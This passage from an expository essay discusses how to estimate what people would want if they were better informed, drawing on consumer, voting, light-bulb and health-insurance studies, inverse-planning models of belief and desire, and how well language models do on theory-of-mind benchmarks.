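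They also give different results for the third row if the truth would have put Hannah off. If we count actual desires, she loses 80 points by missing the bar and would have been better off never wanting it. Under limited correction, she has missed nothing she would have wanted. The second result seems closer to the truth, although ten years of wistfulness may well be unpleasant in themselves.

Full correction can lead to different advice from either. A fully informed Hannah might know that she would dislike the reading for four years and then come to love it. She might therefore recommend the bar even to a Hannah who would lose interest on hearing the truth. Heathwood's sums could support the same advice if they covered a whole career, since Hannah would eventually want the life she had.

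Whether limited correction gives the same result depends on why Hannah would lose interest. If she assumes she would always hate the reading, that is another false belief for the aunt to correct. But she may not want to spend four years of her twenties on work she dislikes, and she isn't mistaken about that.

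## Comparing informed and uninformed people

An informed-desire test depends on what Hannah would want if she had the right beliefs about barristers. Her aunt can't observe that directly, but she could estimate it from other people's real choices in two ways. She could find people who already know the facts and are otherwise like Hannah, and look at what they choose. Or she could tell the facts to some people, picked at random, and compare their choices with everyone else's.

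The first method could easily mislead the aunt. If she asked practicing barristers whether they would choose the job again, most might say yes because the ones who hated reading have left. Those who stayed know what Hannah doesn't, but they may also want different things than she does. It would be better to ask students who wanted to be barristers for the same reasons as Hannah and then spent a month watching barristers at work.

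### Learning from people who already know

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, which had the same dose of the same active ingredient. People who paid the extra $4.30 may have thought Bayer worked better, or they may just have liked having the familiar box in the cupboard. To find out how much of the demand for brands comes from mistakes, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, looked at what experts buy for themselves.

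The researchers used records of purchases that American households scanned by barcode from 2004 to 2011. They also surveyed the households about their jobs and asked them to identify the active ingredients of five well-known painkillers. People who knew all five bought store brands for nearly 85 percent of their headache pills, compared with just over 60 percent for people who knew none. But thrift might lead people both to buy cheaper pills and to read the labels, so the researchers turned to occupation, because people don't choose their jobs based on a preference for cheap aspirin.

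Their main comparison covers 279,499 purchases by 39,555 households. The average shopper bought a national brand 26 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for pharmacists. Pharmacists and doctors were still 15 percentage points more likely than other people to buy the store brand after the researchers adjusted for income and other characteristics and compared purchases from the same chain, in the same area and quarter.

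This gap measures other people's mistakes only if pharmacists and everyone else would get the same real benefit from a brand. That benefit needn't be zero, since Bayer could be more reliable or more comforting. But if pharmacists had different tastes, or got free samples at work, we could learn little from their choices about what other people would want if informed.

Bronnenberg and colleagues looked for signs of such differences. Free samples can't explain much, because the gap was almost as large among shoppers who were not currently employed. Pharmacists and doctors didn't buy more store-brand salt and sugar, as they should have if health experts disliked paying for brands in general. If knowledge explains the gap, the gap should shrink among equally informed people. It fell from 15 points to 3, which is too small to distinguish from zero, among shoppers who identified every ingredient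 and thought store brands just as safe.

Chefs were also 11 points more likely than other people to buy store-brand headache pills, which is harder to explain by what they know. The researchers suggest that some of the chefs' expertise carries over. Perhaps people who have learned that expensive sugar is just sugar become suspicious of expensive aspirin. But the result would be the same if chefs cared less about brands in general. That would also weaken the parallel evidence from food, where chefs choose store brands for 77 percent of their salt, sugar and baking soda purchases, compared with 60 percent for the average shopper.

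Even if tastes are the same, the information might change how well the product works. Suppose a shopper thinks that Bayer is worth $6 more to her than the store brand and pays the extra $4.30. If it is really worth only $1 more, telling her the truth makes her $3.30 better off. But if her faith in Bayer makes it relieve her headaches better, it may really be worth $6 more to her until someone tells her that the pills are the same. She then switches and ends up $1.70 worse off. Her purchases are identical in the two cases, so a researcher would also have to ask about her headaches to tell them apart. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't allow for this kind of placebo effect.

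### Enlightened preferences

Political scientists have used the same approach to study votes and opinions. They estimate what someone would choose if they were as well informed as the best-informed people who are otherwise like them, and call this estimate an "enlightened preference." In *The Impact of Information Effects*, Althaus (2010) traces the problem of telling when people's opinions are at odds with their interests back to Karl Marx's idea of false consciousness, and says that students of politics have struggled with it ever since.

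Larry Bartels estimated such preferences for the American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He started with surveys that recorded how people voted, what they were like, and how much they knew about politics. He then fitted an equation that lets a characteristic such as age or income affect informed and uninformed voters differently. In simplified form, it is:

P(votes for the incumbent) = Φ(*I* × *a* + (1 − *I*) × *b*)

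Here *I* is how well informed the voter is, from 0 to 1. The number *a* sums up how the voter's characteristics would affect a fully informed person's vote, and *b* does the same for a completely uninformed person. Φ is the standard function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. For example, a hypothetical voter with *I* = 0.4, *a* = −0.25 and *b* = 0.25 has a sum in the brackets of 0.05, which gives her a 52 percent chance of voting for the incumbent. To estimate her enlightened preference, we set *I* to 1 and keep everything else the same. The sum becomes −0.25, and her chance falls to 40 percent.

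In Bartels's *Uninformed votes* (1996), people's actual chance of voting for a candidate differed from their estimated chance if fully informed by about ten percentage points on average. Many of these differences cancelled out across the country, but Bartels explains in *The Irrational Electorate* that overall results still differed from the fully informed estimates by an average of three points, enough to decide a close election. Incumbents generally did better than they would have with informed voters. Similar estimates from American opinion polls suggest that the public can look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed.

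The assumption that both groups want the same things is less plausible for informed and uninformed voters than for pharmacists and lawyers choosing an aspirin. People often learn about politics because they already care about it, and two people of the same age, sex and income can care about very different things. If an estimate changed a lot when researchers added another characteristic to the equation, such as religion, that would be a warning sign. A better check would be to inform some of the less informed voters and see whether they moved toward their supposed enlightened preferences.

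For the comparison to work, well-informed people also have to be right about the facts that matter. In a 1988 survey that Bartels cites, most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 percent to 4.1 percent. He adds that people who are generally well informed are often the most prone to such mistakes. If so, setting *I* to 1 may replace some voters' ignorance with the partisan bias of better-informed voters.

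### Informing people at random

Random assignment largely solves the problem of different tastes, because it tends to make large groups similar. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) used random assignment to study the choice between incandescent light bulbs and compact fluorescent bulbs, which needed a quarter of the electricity. Their main experiment had 1,533 participants from a nationally representative American panel, each with $10 to spend. Most of them made 15 choices between one fluorescent bulb and four incandescent bulbs at various prices, read two screens of information, and then made 15 more choices. The researchers picked one of each person's choices at random and sent the bulbs selected, which gave participants a reason to choose sincerely.

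The treated participants read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, and had to type in the difference. The control group read about topics such as trends in bulb sales. Learning the costs raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb, relative to the incandescent ones, by an average of $2.30. When the two packages cost the same, about 77 percent of the treated group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group.

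The net number of people who switch can be a poor guide to how mistaken people were. Suppose a fluorescent bulb is worth $1 more to Ann than an incandescent one, but she thinks it is worth $2 less, while Ben makes the opposite mistake. If we inform both, they swap bulbs. Sales of each kind stay the same, although Ann and Ben had each misjudged the difference by $3. Allcott and Taubinsky avoided this problem by comparing each person's choices before and after the information. Among people who had slightly preferred the incandescent bulbs, the value they placed on the fluorescent bulb rose by an average of $2.11. A standard calculation from market shares and prices would have estimated the rise at only $0.94.

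These changes measure people's earlier mistakes only if the information corrects beliefs, or draws attention to neglected facts, and does nothing else. Allcott and Taubinsky call such information a "pure nudge", and they describe the assumption as "perhaps the greatest weakness of this approach". The assumption would fail if people chose fluorescent bulbs to please the researchers. In that case, a more balanced message should have had less effect, but valuations rose by almost as much among participants who also read that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up. People who scored high on a personality scale for adapting to what others expect didn't respond more strongly either.

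The information may also have taught people too little. In a later survey, only about 30 percent of the treated group gave roughly the right figure for the electricity savings. The effect on those people was about a third larger, so $2.30 may be too low. But in a second experiment, in four home-improvement stores, giving shoppers information had no detectable effect on which bulbs they bought. Allcott and Taubinsky suggest that shoppers in the control group may have had other information available, which would mean that shoppers had less to learn, or that the store may have been too distracting, which would mean that the treated shoppers had not really been informed.

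The screen about costs is close to the limited correction that Hannah's aunt might try, since it changed only a few beliefs. The comparison with pharmacists is less selective because, as Bronnenberg and colleagues point out, a pharmacist also knows which facts matter and how to make a good decision about medicine. Their results don't separate the effects of these kinds of knowledge.

### When misinformation looks like caution

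Measuring misinformation can also change what a choice seems to reveal about someone's deeper preferences. Handel and Kolstad (2013), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, studied a firm with over 50,000 employees, who chose between two health plans. One was comprehensive. The other had lower premiums, but employees paid more of their medical bills before the insurance took over. Many chose the comprehensive plan even though they could have expected to save a lot with the cheaper one, at little extra risk. An economist who assumed they understood both plans would conclude that they were extremely reluctant to take financial risks.

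But many employees didn't know that both plans covered the same doctors and treatments. Handel and Kolstad surveyed 4,500 of them, chosen at random, and linked the answers to each person's medical claims and choice of plan. About 20 percent wrongly believed that the comprehensive plan gave access to more doctors or treatments, and another 30 percent weren't sure. People with the false belief gave up $2,267 more, on average, by choosing the comprehensive plan than people who knew the truth.

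Handel and Kolstad used a standard model of caution in which the utility of gaining *x* dollars is −e^(−γ*x*), and a larger γ means more dislike of risk. When they ignored misinformation, their estimate of γ averaged 0.0016. To see what that means, imagine a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads. Someone with this γ would refuse to play if tails cost more than $367, because at that point the average of e^(−1.6) and e^(0.587) is 1, the same as for not playing. The estimate fell as they added other explanations of why people chose as they did:

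| What the model allows for | Largest loss accepted on tails | Estimated harm per person from the extra risk if everyone had the cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|
| Caution only | $367 | $511 |
| Caution and a tendency to stay in the same plan | $812 | $148 |
| Those two, plus misinformation and expected hassle | $913 | $62 |

Most of the change in the coin toss comes from accounting for people's tendency to stay in the same plan. Also accounting for misinformation and hassle changes the coin toss less, but it more than halves the estimated harm from moving everyone to the cheaper plan, which the firm later did. Not all of that reduction can be due to false beliefs, since some employees may have been right that the cheaper plan would take more of their time. These figures come from the working paper. In the published version, Handel and Kolstad (2015) again report that their survey measures are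 important predictors of people's choices.

This design assumes that employees' false beliefs influenced their choices, and not the other way round. The survey went out soon after people had chosen, so some may have decided that the comprehensive plan had better doctors because they were paying for it. Others may have known more about the cheaper plan because they had used it. Handel and Kolstad checked for both problems, but telling some employees the truth before the next round of choices would be a more convincing test. If those employees still made the same choices, their false beliefs were probably just excuses for choosing as they did.

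### Is there a rational chooser inside?

Economists often remove the mistakes from a person's choices and treat what remains as the person's true preferences. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this "preference purification" and criticize it. They argue that economists who do this picture a person as a perfectly rational chooser, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They see no good psychological reason to think that such a chooser exists.

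One of their examples is a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is displayed more prominently. He knows what both are like, and even with unlimited attention and powers of reasoning, he might still feel more like cake when the cake is at the front. If so, he has made no error to correct, and there is perhaps no fact about which one he really prefers.

The objection is less damaging to the aspirin study, where many shoppers didn't know a plain fact about the pills, than to the health-plan study, which assumes that each employee has a stable degree of caution and follows a formula. Any unmeasured influence on the employee's choice can end up in the estimate of caution, as the first row of the table suggests.

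Douglas Bernheim replies that behavioral welfare economics doesn't need an inner rational chooser. In the framework he published with Antonio Rangel in 2009, economists start with all of a person's choices and set aside those made while misunderstanding the options. One thing counts as better than another only if, in the choices that remain, the person never picks the second when the first is available. Allcott and Taubinsky apply this idea to light bulbs by discarding the uninformed choices wherever the two groups differ. The cafeteria customer, however, understands his options, so both of his choices remain and neither food counts as better. That seems right, though it doesn't help the manager decide how to arrange the display.

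Daniel Hausman also denies that correcting preferences commits anyone to believing in an inner rational agent. His point is easier to see if preferences are only evidence of welfare, as he thinks they are. We can tell that the man with the petrol is mistaken without assuming that his preferences about cake and fruit, or anything else, are consistent.

These replies work best when we can say what the person got wrong. Allcott and Taubinsky estimated that banning incandescent bulbs would make consumers worse off by $0.44 per package, because many people still strongly preferred those bulbs after learning the costs. But they also noticed that many informed people valued the two packages almost equally, which is odd if those people cared about saving $40. As an illustration, they supposed that these people were making some further mistake, and that the fluorescent bulb was worth an average of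 $7.66 more to them. On that assumption, the ban would make consumers better off by $1.22 per package. Nobody had identified the further mistake, though, and Allcott and Taubinsky point out that these people may have expected to break the bulb or throw it away long before the eight years were up.

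## Inferring beliefs and goals together from behavior

An onlooker, unlike the researchers who studied light bulbs, often has only one person to go on, who has already acted and isn't around to answer questions. Inverse planning is a way to infer what such a person believed and wanted from what they did. The onlooker considers various combinations of goals and beliefs, works out how someone with each combination would have acted, and favors the combinations that make the person's actual behavior likely.

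Psychologists use the method to model how ordinary people understand one another. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum assumed that the person being observed knew the whole situation, so only the goal was uncertain. They later modeled beliefs and desires together in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others think and want.

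### Two glasses

Two glasses of clear liquid stand on a table. The left one holds petrol, the right one holds water, and a man takes the left one. He may want petrol, or he may think it is gin. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The onlooker starts by listing what the man might want. Each goal is a reward function, which gives a number for how much he values each outcome. If he wants gin, he values gin at 3, water at 1 and petrol at −5. If he wants petrol, he values petrol at 3, water at 1 and gin at 0. The onlooker also lists what the man might believe. Suppose he knows that the right glass holds water, and believes either that the left glass holds gin or, correctly, that it holds petrol. The onlooker then has four combinations of goal and belief to consider.

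The onlooker then plans for each man by working out what each action would be worth to him, given his beliefs. Here a glance at the list is enough, because the man makes only one choice and is sure what each glass holds. A gin-lover who thinks the left glass holds gin expects 3 from it and 1 from the other. For someone crossing a town to find lunch, planning would mean comparing whole routes.

People don't always pick the best option, so the onlooker turns these values into probabilities with the softmax choice rule:

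P(*a*) = exp(α × EU(*a*)) / Σ exp(α × EU(*a*′))

EU(*a*) is the expected utility of an action, and the sum covers every action open to the person. The scale α sets how reliably people choose what looks best to them. At α = 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they nearly always take the option that looks best. With α = 2, a gin-lover who expects gin takes the left glass with probability e^6 / (e^6 + e^2), or 0.982. A gin-lover who knows the glass holds petrol takes it about six times in a million.

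Finally, the onlooker applies Bayes' theorem, multiplying each of these probabilities by how likely such a man was in the first place and dividing by the total:

P(goal, belief | action) = P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal) × P(belief) / P(action)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of a goal and a belief once the onlooker has seen the action. P(action | goal, belief) comes from the softmax rule. P(goal) and P(belief) are the priors, the onlooker's estimates before seeing the action. P(action) is the product of these three terms, summed over all four men. Multiplying the two priors assumes that gin-lovers and petrol-wanters are equally likely to mistake petrol for gin. In this example, 98 percent of men are gin-lovers, 2 percent are petrol-wanters, and the chance of the mistake is 0.1.

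| Who he might be | Prior | Probability that he takes the left glass | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gin-lover who thinks it is gin | 0.098 | 0.982 | 0.09624 | 84.3% |
| Gin-lover who knows it is petrol | 0.882 | 0.000006 | 0.00001 | under 0.01% |
| Petrol-wanter who thinks it is gin | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.00024 | 0.2% |
| Petrol-wanter who knows it is petrol | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.01768 | 15.5% |

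So a good host would conclude that the man is probably a gin-lover who has made a mistake. An observer who assumes that people know what they are drinking considers only the second and fourth rows. This observer starts out 98 percent sure that the man doesn't want petrol but ends up over 99.9 percent sure that he does, because a well-informed gin-lover would almost never take it.

The host's answer depends heavily on the prior probability of the false belief. The mistaken gin-lover and the well-informed petrol-wanter are equally likely to take the left glass, so the host can only compare how common the two sorts of men are. If one man in a hundred would mistake the petrol for gin, the probability of a gin-lover falls to about 33 percent. The two explanations are equally likely when the chance of the mistake is 2 percent, the same as the share of petrol-wanters. A host who noticed ice and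 a slice of lemon in the petrol should put that chance well above 10 percent.

### What the person can see

The mistaken gin-lover and the petrol-wanter would behave differently if they learned what was in the glass. Suppose the man lifts the left glass, smells it, puts it down and takes the water. Anyone can recognize petrol by its smell, so the onlooker now gives all four men the correct belief and scores the second choice the same way as the first. The mistaken gin-lover was nearly certain to switch, but a petrol-wanter had only a 0.018 probability of switching. The probability that the man is a gin-lover who made a mistake rises from 84 percent to 99.7 percent. Even if only one man in a hundred makes the mistake, the probability rises from 33 percent to 96 percent. If he had smelled the glass and drunk it anyway, he would almost certainly be a petrol-wanter.

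Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give a general formula that includes this extra step. With *V* for what the person sees, it is:

P(*B*₀, *B*₁, *D*, *V*, *S* | *A*) ∝ P(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) × P(*B*₁ | *V*, *B*₀) × P(*V* | *S*) × P(*B*₀, *D*, *S*)

From right to left, the terms follow the order of events. The last term is the prior probability of the situation *S*, the person's desires *D* and their initial beliefs *B*₀ together. P(*V* | *S*) is the probability that they see *V* in that situation, which depends on where they stand and what blocks their view. P(*B*₁ | *V*, *B*₀) is the probability that they then come to believe *B*₁, assuming they revise their beliefs sensibly. P(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) is the softmax probability of the action, given the revised beliefs and the desires. The sign ∝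 means "is proportional to", and the onlooker still has to divide by the total to get a probability. For a longer series of actions, the onlooker repeats the terms for seeing, revising and acting at every step and keeps the desires fixed.

Baker and colleagues tested this model with animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks serve the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. From his office the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. A building hides the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked, and the Mexican truck hasn't come that day. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

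People who watched this concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck, though it never appeared. The model's inferences match theirs. Walking takes effort, so the student would not have passed the Korean truck unless he hoped for something better, and his turning back showed that the Lebanese truck wasn't it. An observer who assumed the student already knew what was behind the building could not explain the trip, since no food preference would justify walking there and straight back.

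Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and of three simpler ones. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be none:

| Model | Correlation with people's ratings of desires | Correlation with people's ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
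| Assumes that the student's beliefs are true | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only the direction in which he moves | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model that assumes true beliefs does worse on both desires and beliefs, as it did with the petrol. The full model's fit of 0.91 is a little less impressive than it looks, because the scenarios fall into seven types and the desire ratings hardly varied within a type. The model predicted the differences between types very well but not the small differences within them. The rule about direction matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model, though its belief predictions mostly fell into two clusters.

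In a second experiment, 176 participants knew the person's tastes and had to work out the locations of three food carts they couldn't see from the person's path. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the model that assumes true beliefs. An onlooker can therefore use the same calculation to learn about the world, if the person knows something that the onlooker doesn't.

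These correlations measure agreement with other onlookers. The student was a triangle on a screen, so there was no right answer about what it believed or wanted. Baker and colleagues think that people may plan efficiently when they walk toward food, in which case onlookers who expect them to would often be right. They add that onlookers may also expect efficient planning in decisions that people plan badly.

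### False belief or temptation

A detour needn't involve a false belief, since people sometimes take a longer route to avoid something. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) added temptation as another possible explanation. The people in its examples walk around a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. To them, a reward *d* steps away is worth only 1 / (1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. This hyperbolic discounting can make people change their minds as a reward gets closer. For example, someone may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

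An example with invented values and *k* = 1 shows how that can lead a person astray. Lunch at the cafe is worth 10 to Alice and donuts are worth 6. The cafe is four steps away, and she will pass a donut store after three. At the start, the cafe counts for 10/5, or 2, and the donuts for 6/4, or 1.5, so she sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut store, the donuts count for their full 6 and the cafe for 10/2, or 5, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call someone like Alice naive, because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the change, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut store and eats at the cafe.

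Unless Alice was wandering at random, her path shows roughly how much she values the cafe. If it had been worth less than 7.5 to her, she would have gone straight for the donuts, and if it had been worth more than 12, she would have walked past them. So the cafe must be worth between 7.5 and 12 to her, which is more than the donuts she ate. The model that Evans and colleagues built gives a similar result, that she likes the cafe better than the donuts, but not too much better.

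Beth's longer route also goes by the noodle shop. Suppose the shop is closed and the onlooker can't tell whether Beth knew. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. In the model, her route is good evidence that she loves noodles if she firmly believed the shop was open, but no evidence about noodles if she knew it was closed. If she wanted noodles, a friend could help by telling her the shop's opening hours. If she was avoiding the donuts, the friend could instead suggest a lunch place well away from any.

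Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same paths. In one experiment, 120 participants knew that the person on the map was well informed and seemed to prefer the cafe. They rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes, with Alice giving in to it and Beth avoiding it. In another experiment, 71 participants knew nothing about the person's knowledge or tastes and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains Alice's path only if the values fall within a narrow range, like the one from 7.5 to 12.

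In the last experiment, 50 participants saw the same person choose donuts on two days and the cafe on one, taking Beth's longer route to the cafe. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, even though the person had chosen it less often. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the trip to the cafe as random noise. Of the participants, 54 percent said the person preferred the cafe.

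The 54 percent, or 27 of 50 participants, is weak support for the model, though Evans and colleagues present it as a match for the model's 0.59. An even split falls within their reported margin of error of 7 points either way. The two figures also measure different things, because all 50 participants would have chosen the cafe if each had been 59 percent sure of it. The result counts against the simple rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often, which about half of the participants rejected. Evans and colleagues themselves say the field needs a better standard for such algorithms than what other people infer.

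### Judging sentences about beliefs

People often explain behavior by what someone believed, as when one participant wrote of Alice's path, "He did not know there was a closer location". Inverse planning can check such statements against behavior. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed 100 participants a player in a maze trying to reach one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and some of the keys were in closed boxes. The player knew what was in the boxes, but the participants didn't. If the player needed a blue key and walked straight past box 1, participants doubted the sentence "The player believes that there is a blue key in box 1."

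To model these judgments, the researchers had a language model translate each sentence into a logical formula. They used inverse planning to assign a probability to every combination of gem and box contents, then added up the probabilities of the combinations in which the sentence was true. The results correlated at 0.92 with people's ratings of the sentences and at 0.93 with their judgments about which gem the player wanted.

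That player never had a false belief. Ying, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, allowed false beliefs and let people write the sentences themselves. Many sentences contained words such as "might" and "must", which the researchers treated as thresholds on the player's subjective probability. In their model, the player believes that a key might be in a box if she gives it a probability of at least 0.20, that it is there at 0.75, and that it must be there at 0.95. They chose these thresholds to fit people's ratings. The model's correlation with those ratings was 0.76, but it fell to 0.10 when they required the player's beliefs to be true.

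The first of these models fitted people's ratings better when it treated each sentence as equally likely to be true or false before the player moved, and the second model keeps that assumption. In the example of the two glasses, the man is about 49 times as likely to take the left glass if he thinks it is gin as if he knows it is petrol. An onlooker who starts from even odds would therefore rate "he thinks it is gin" at 98 percent, whether one man in ten makes that mistake or one in a hundred. The right answers in those two cases are about 84 percent and 33 percent. If people rate sentences in this way, they respond to how well the behavior supports a belief and neglect how rare the belief is. A model could then match their ratings closely and still be a poor guide to whether the man thought he was drinking gin.

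### How language models do

Language models can read or watch a scene and answer questions about it directly, without anyone writing out the goals and probabilities. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this, with 600 two-choice questions about 134 videos of simulated people looking for things at home. In one example, Emily passes a wine glass on the kitchen table, opens and closes one cabinet, and heads for another. There is a cupcake in the microwave, which she hasn't opened. She is more likely to be looking for a cupcake than a wine glass, because she could already have picked up the wine glass.

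People answered 93 percent of the questions correctly. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, answered 44 percent correctly, which is worse than guessing. When somebody opened a container and closed it again without taking anything, GPT-4V identified the goal correctly only 4 percent of the time. Jin and colleagues suspect that it chose one of the things in the container as the goal. Concluding that the man with the two glasses wanted petrol is much the same mistake, because it also confuses what was actually there with what the person wanted.

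By 2026, language models could answer the belief questions about as well as people, but those tested still did no better than guessing on the goal questions. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 alone and as part of PIP-ToM, a system based on inverse planning. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the text without the videos, and tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone and with PDDL-Mind, a program that tracks events.

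| Who answered | Belief questions | Goal questions |
|---|---|---|
| People, video and text | 97.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM | 99.7% | 91.3% |
| People, text only | 91.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, text only | 93.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with PDDL-Mind, text only | 92.7% | 89.0% |

Both companies have since released stronger models, which may well do better without help. Part of the gap is probably because the belief questions state the goal, as in "If Elizabeth has been trying to get a bottle of wine", whereas most of the goal questions require the model to infer the belief as well.

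Both systems help mainly by tracking what each person has had a chance to notice. PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each person has seen, heard and done. It counts an event toward a claim about someone's beliefs only if that person had access to it, and then adjusts the scores in an inverse-planning calculation. Liao and colleagues tested the records on stories in which someone moves an object while another character is away. The system was right about the absent character's belief 22 percent of the time without the records and 99 percent of the time with them. It always got the object's real location right, so without the records it was presumably treating the character as if they knew that location too.

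In PDDL-Mind, a language model turns the story into a list of simple actions, such as opening a cabinet. An ordinary program checks that each action is possible and updates a record of where everything is and who has seen it. The language model then answers the question from that record. Yi and colleagues conclude that such tests measure reading and bookkeeping much more than the ability to reason about beliefs. Their results support this, though keeping track of what people have seen is a large part of working out what they believe. The model still made some errors when the record was correct. In one story, Karen opened a microwave, saw a bag of chips and didn't take it, but the model answered that she was looking for chips.

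Speech makes joint inference harder. In an example from Liao and colleagues, Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. Jessica was trying to help if she thought the magazine was in the cabinet, but she was probably trying to mislead him if she thought it was on the table. On questions about this kind of intention in another test, MuMA-ToM, GPT-5.4 scored 85 percent alone and 89 percent with PIP-ToM, while people scored 94 percent.

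High scores on MMToM-QA show less about real people than they seem to, because a planning program controlled the people in the main set of videos, so they behave much as inverse planning assumes. Jin and colleagues also made a smaller set in which humans controlled the characters. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that one group of evaluators replaced the names of objects and places with letters because some of them violated common sense. This removes misleading clues, but it also prevents a model from using what it knows about where people keep foods such as salmon.

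In nearly all of these studies, the false beliefs are also limited to where something is or whether it is available, like Ruth's mistake about the blue tin. Daniel's mistake was about Marcus's character. Inverse planning could in principle handle his case, but only if the onlooker's list of possible goals included "a friend who can keep a secret" as well as "Marcus's friendship", because the method can't infer a goal that isn't on the list.

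Researchers have begun to use language models to choose which mental states to infer. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), a language model reads a description of a situation and writes a model of the person for that situation, including whichever mental states seem relevant. The system then infers those states by assuming that the person's beliefs fit what they have observed and that they act more or less efficiently.

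Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a model to propose its own explanations of a person's actions, each combining a goal with beliefs, and to give each explanation a probability. An explanation's score is the logarithm of the product of its prior probability and the probability of the actions under that explanation. The model's reward is the average score, weighted by the probabilities it gave, plus a bonus for spreading probability across explanations. The two leading explanations of the man with the glasses are that he wants gin but is mistaken, and that he wants petrol. Putting all the probability on the first would give a reward of −2.34, and splitting it evenly would give −2.50. The best possible reward is −2.17, for giving the first 84 percent and the second 16 percent, which are the probabilities Bayes' theorem would give if those were the only two explanations.

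Small models trained this way outperformed the other methods that Zhang and colleagues tried, in a simple grid world and a simulated household, and used much less computation than explicit inverse planning. The training doesn't need labels for what people were really thinking, which would be very expensive to collect. But without such labels, the choice between explanations that fit the actions equally well depends entirely on the prior. In the grid world, Zhang and colleagues made all goals equally likely. With a prior like that, the model would score highest by assigning equal probability to the person wanting gin and mistaking the petrol for it, and to the person wanting petrol.

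Zhang and colleagues want such models to help people as they act, such as by fetching plates for someone who is setting a table. Getting the beliefs right doesn't guarantee useful help. In 26 cases in *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), a Gemini model described every belief correctly but gave the wrong answer to a question that depended on them. A GPT model chose correctly 70 times while wrong about some of the beliefs, perhaps because a choice can depend on only one of them. Giving a smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, the correct beliefs raised the number of tasks it completed from 22 to 30 out of 40, so it failed the other ten for some other reason.

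## Measuring a person's beliefs before inferring their goals

The host in the petrol example had to guess how many men would mistake petrol for gin, and his conclusion depended heavily on that guess. He could have avoided guessing by first watching the man do something with an obvious goal. Suppose he offers the man $50 to point to a glass of gin, and the man points to the petrol. The man would want the $50 whether he preferred gin or petrol, so the host now knows that he thinks the petrol is gin. If the man then picks up that glass to drink it, the probability that he is a gin-lover is over 99.7 percent, whether one man in ten makes this mistake or one in a hundred. Without the test, the probability was 84 percent at the first rate and 33 percent at the second.

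An onlooker who knows a person's goal in one situation can infer the person's beliefs from their behavior, then use those beliefs to infer their goal in another situation. This works only if the onlooker is right about the first goal and the beliefs stay the same in the second situation. Even then, more than one goal may fit, because several reward functions can explain the same behavior, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

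### What people think the controls do

A driver who skids on an icy road may be steering well for the dry road she thinks she is on. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used mistakes like this to infer what people believe about the effects of their actions. They call these beliefs a person's internal dynamics.

Their method, inverse soft Q-learning, starts with tasks whose reward functions are known. For each task *i*, it uses two equations:

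Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) = Σ T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [R*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γV*ᵢ*(*s*′)]

V*ᵢ*(*s*) = log Σ exp Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*)

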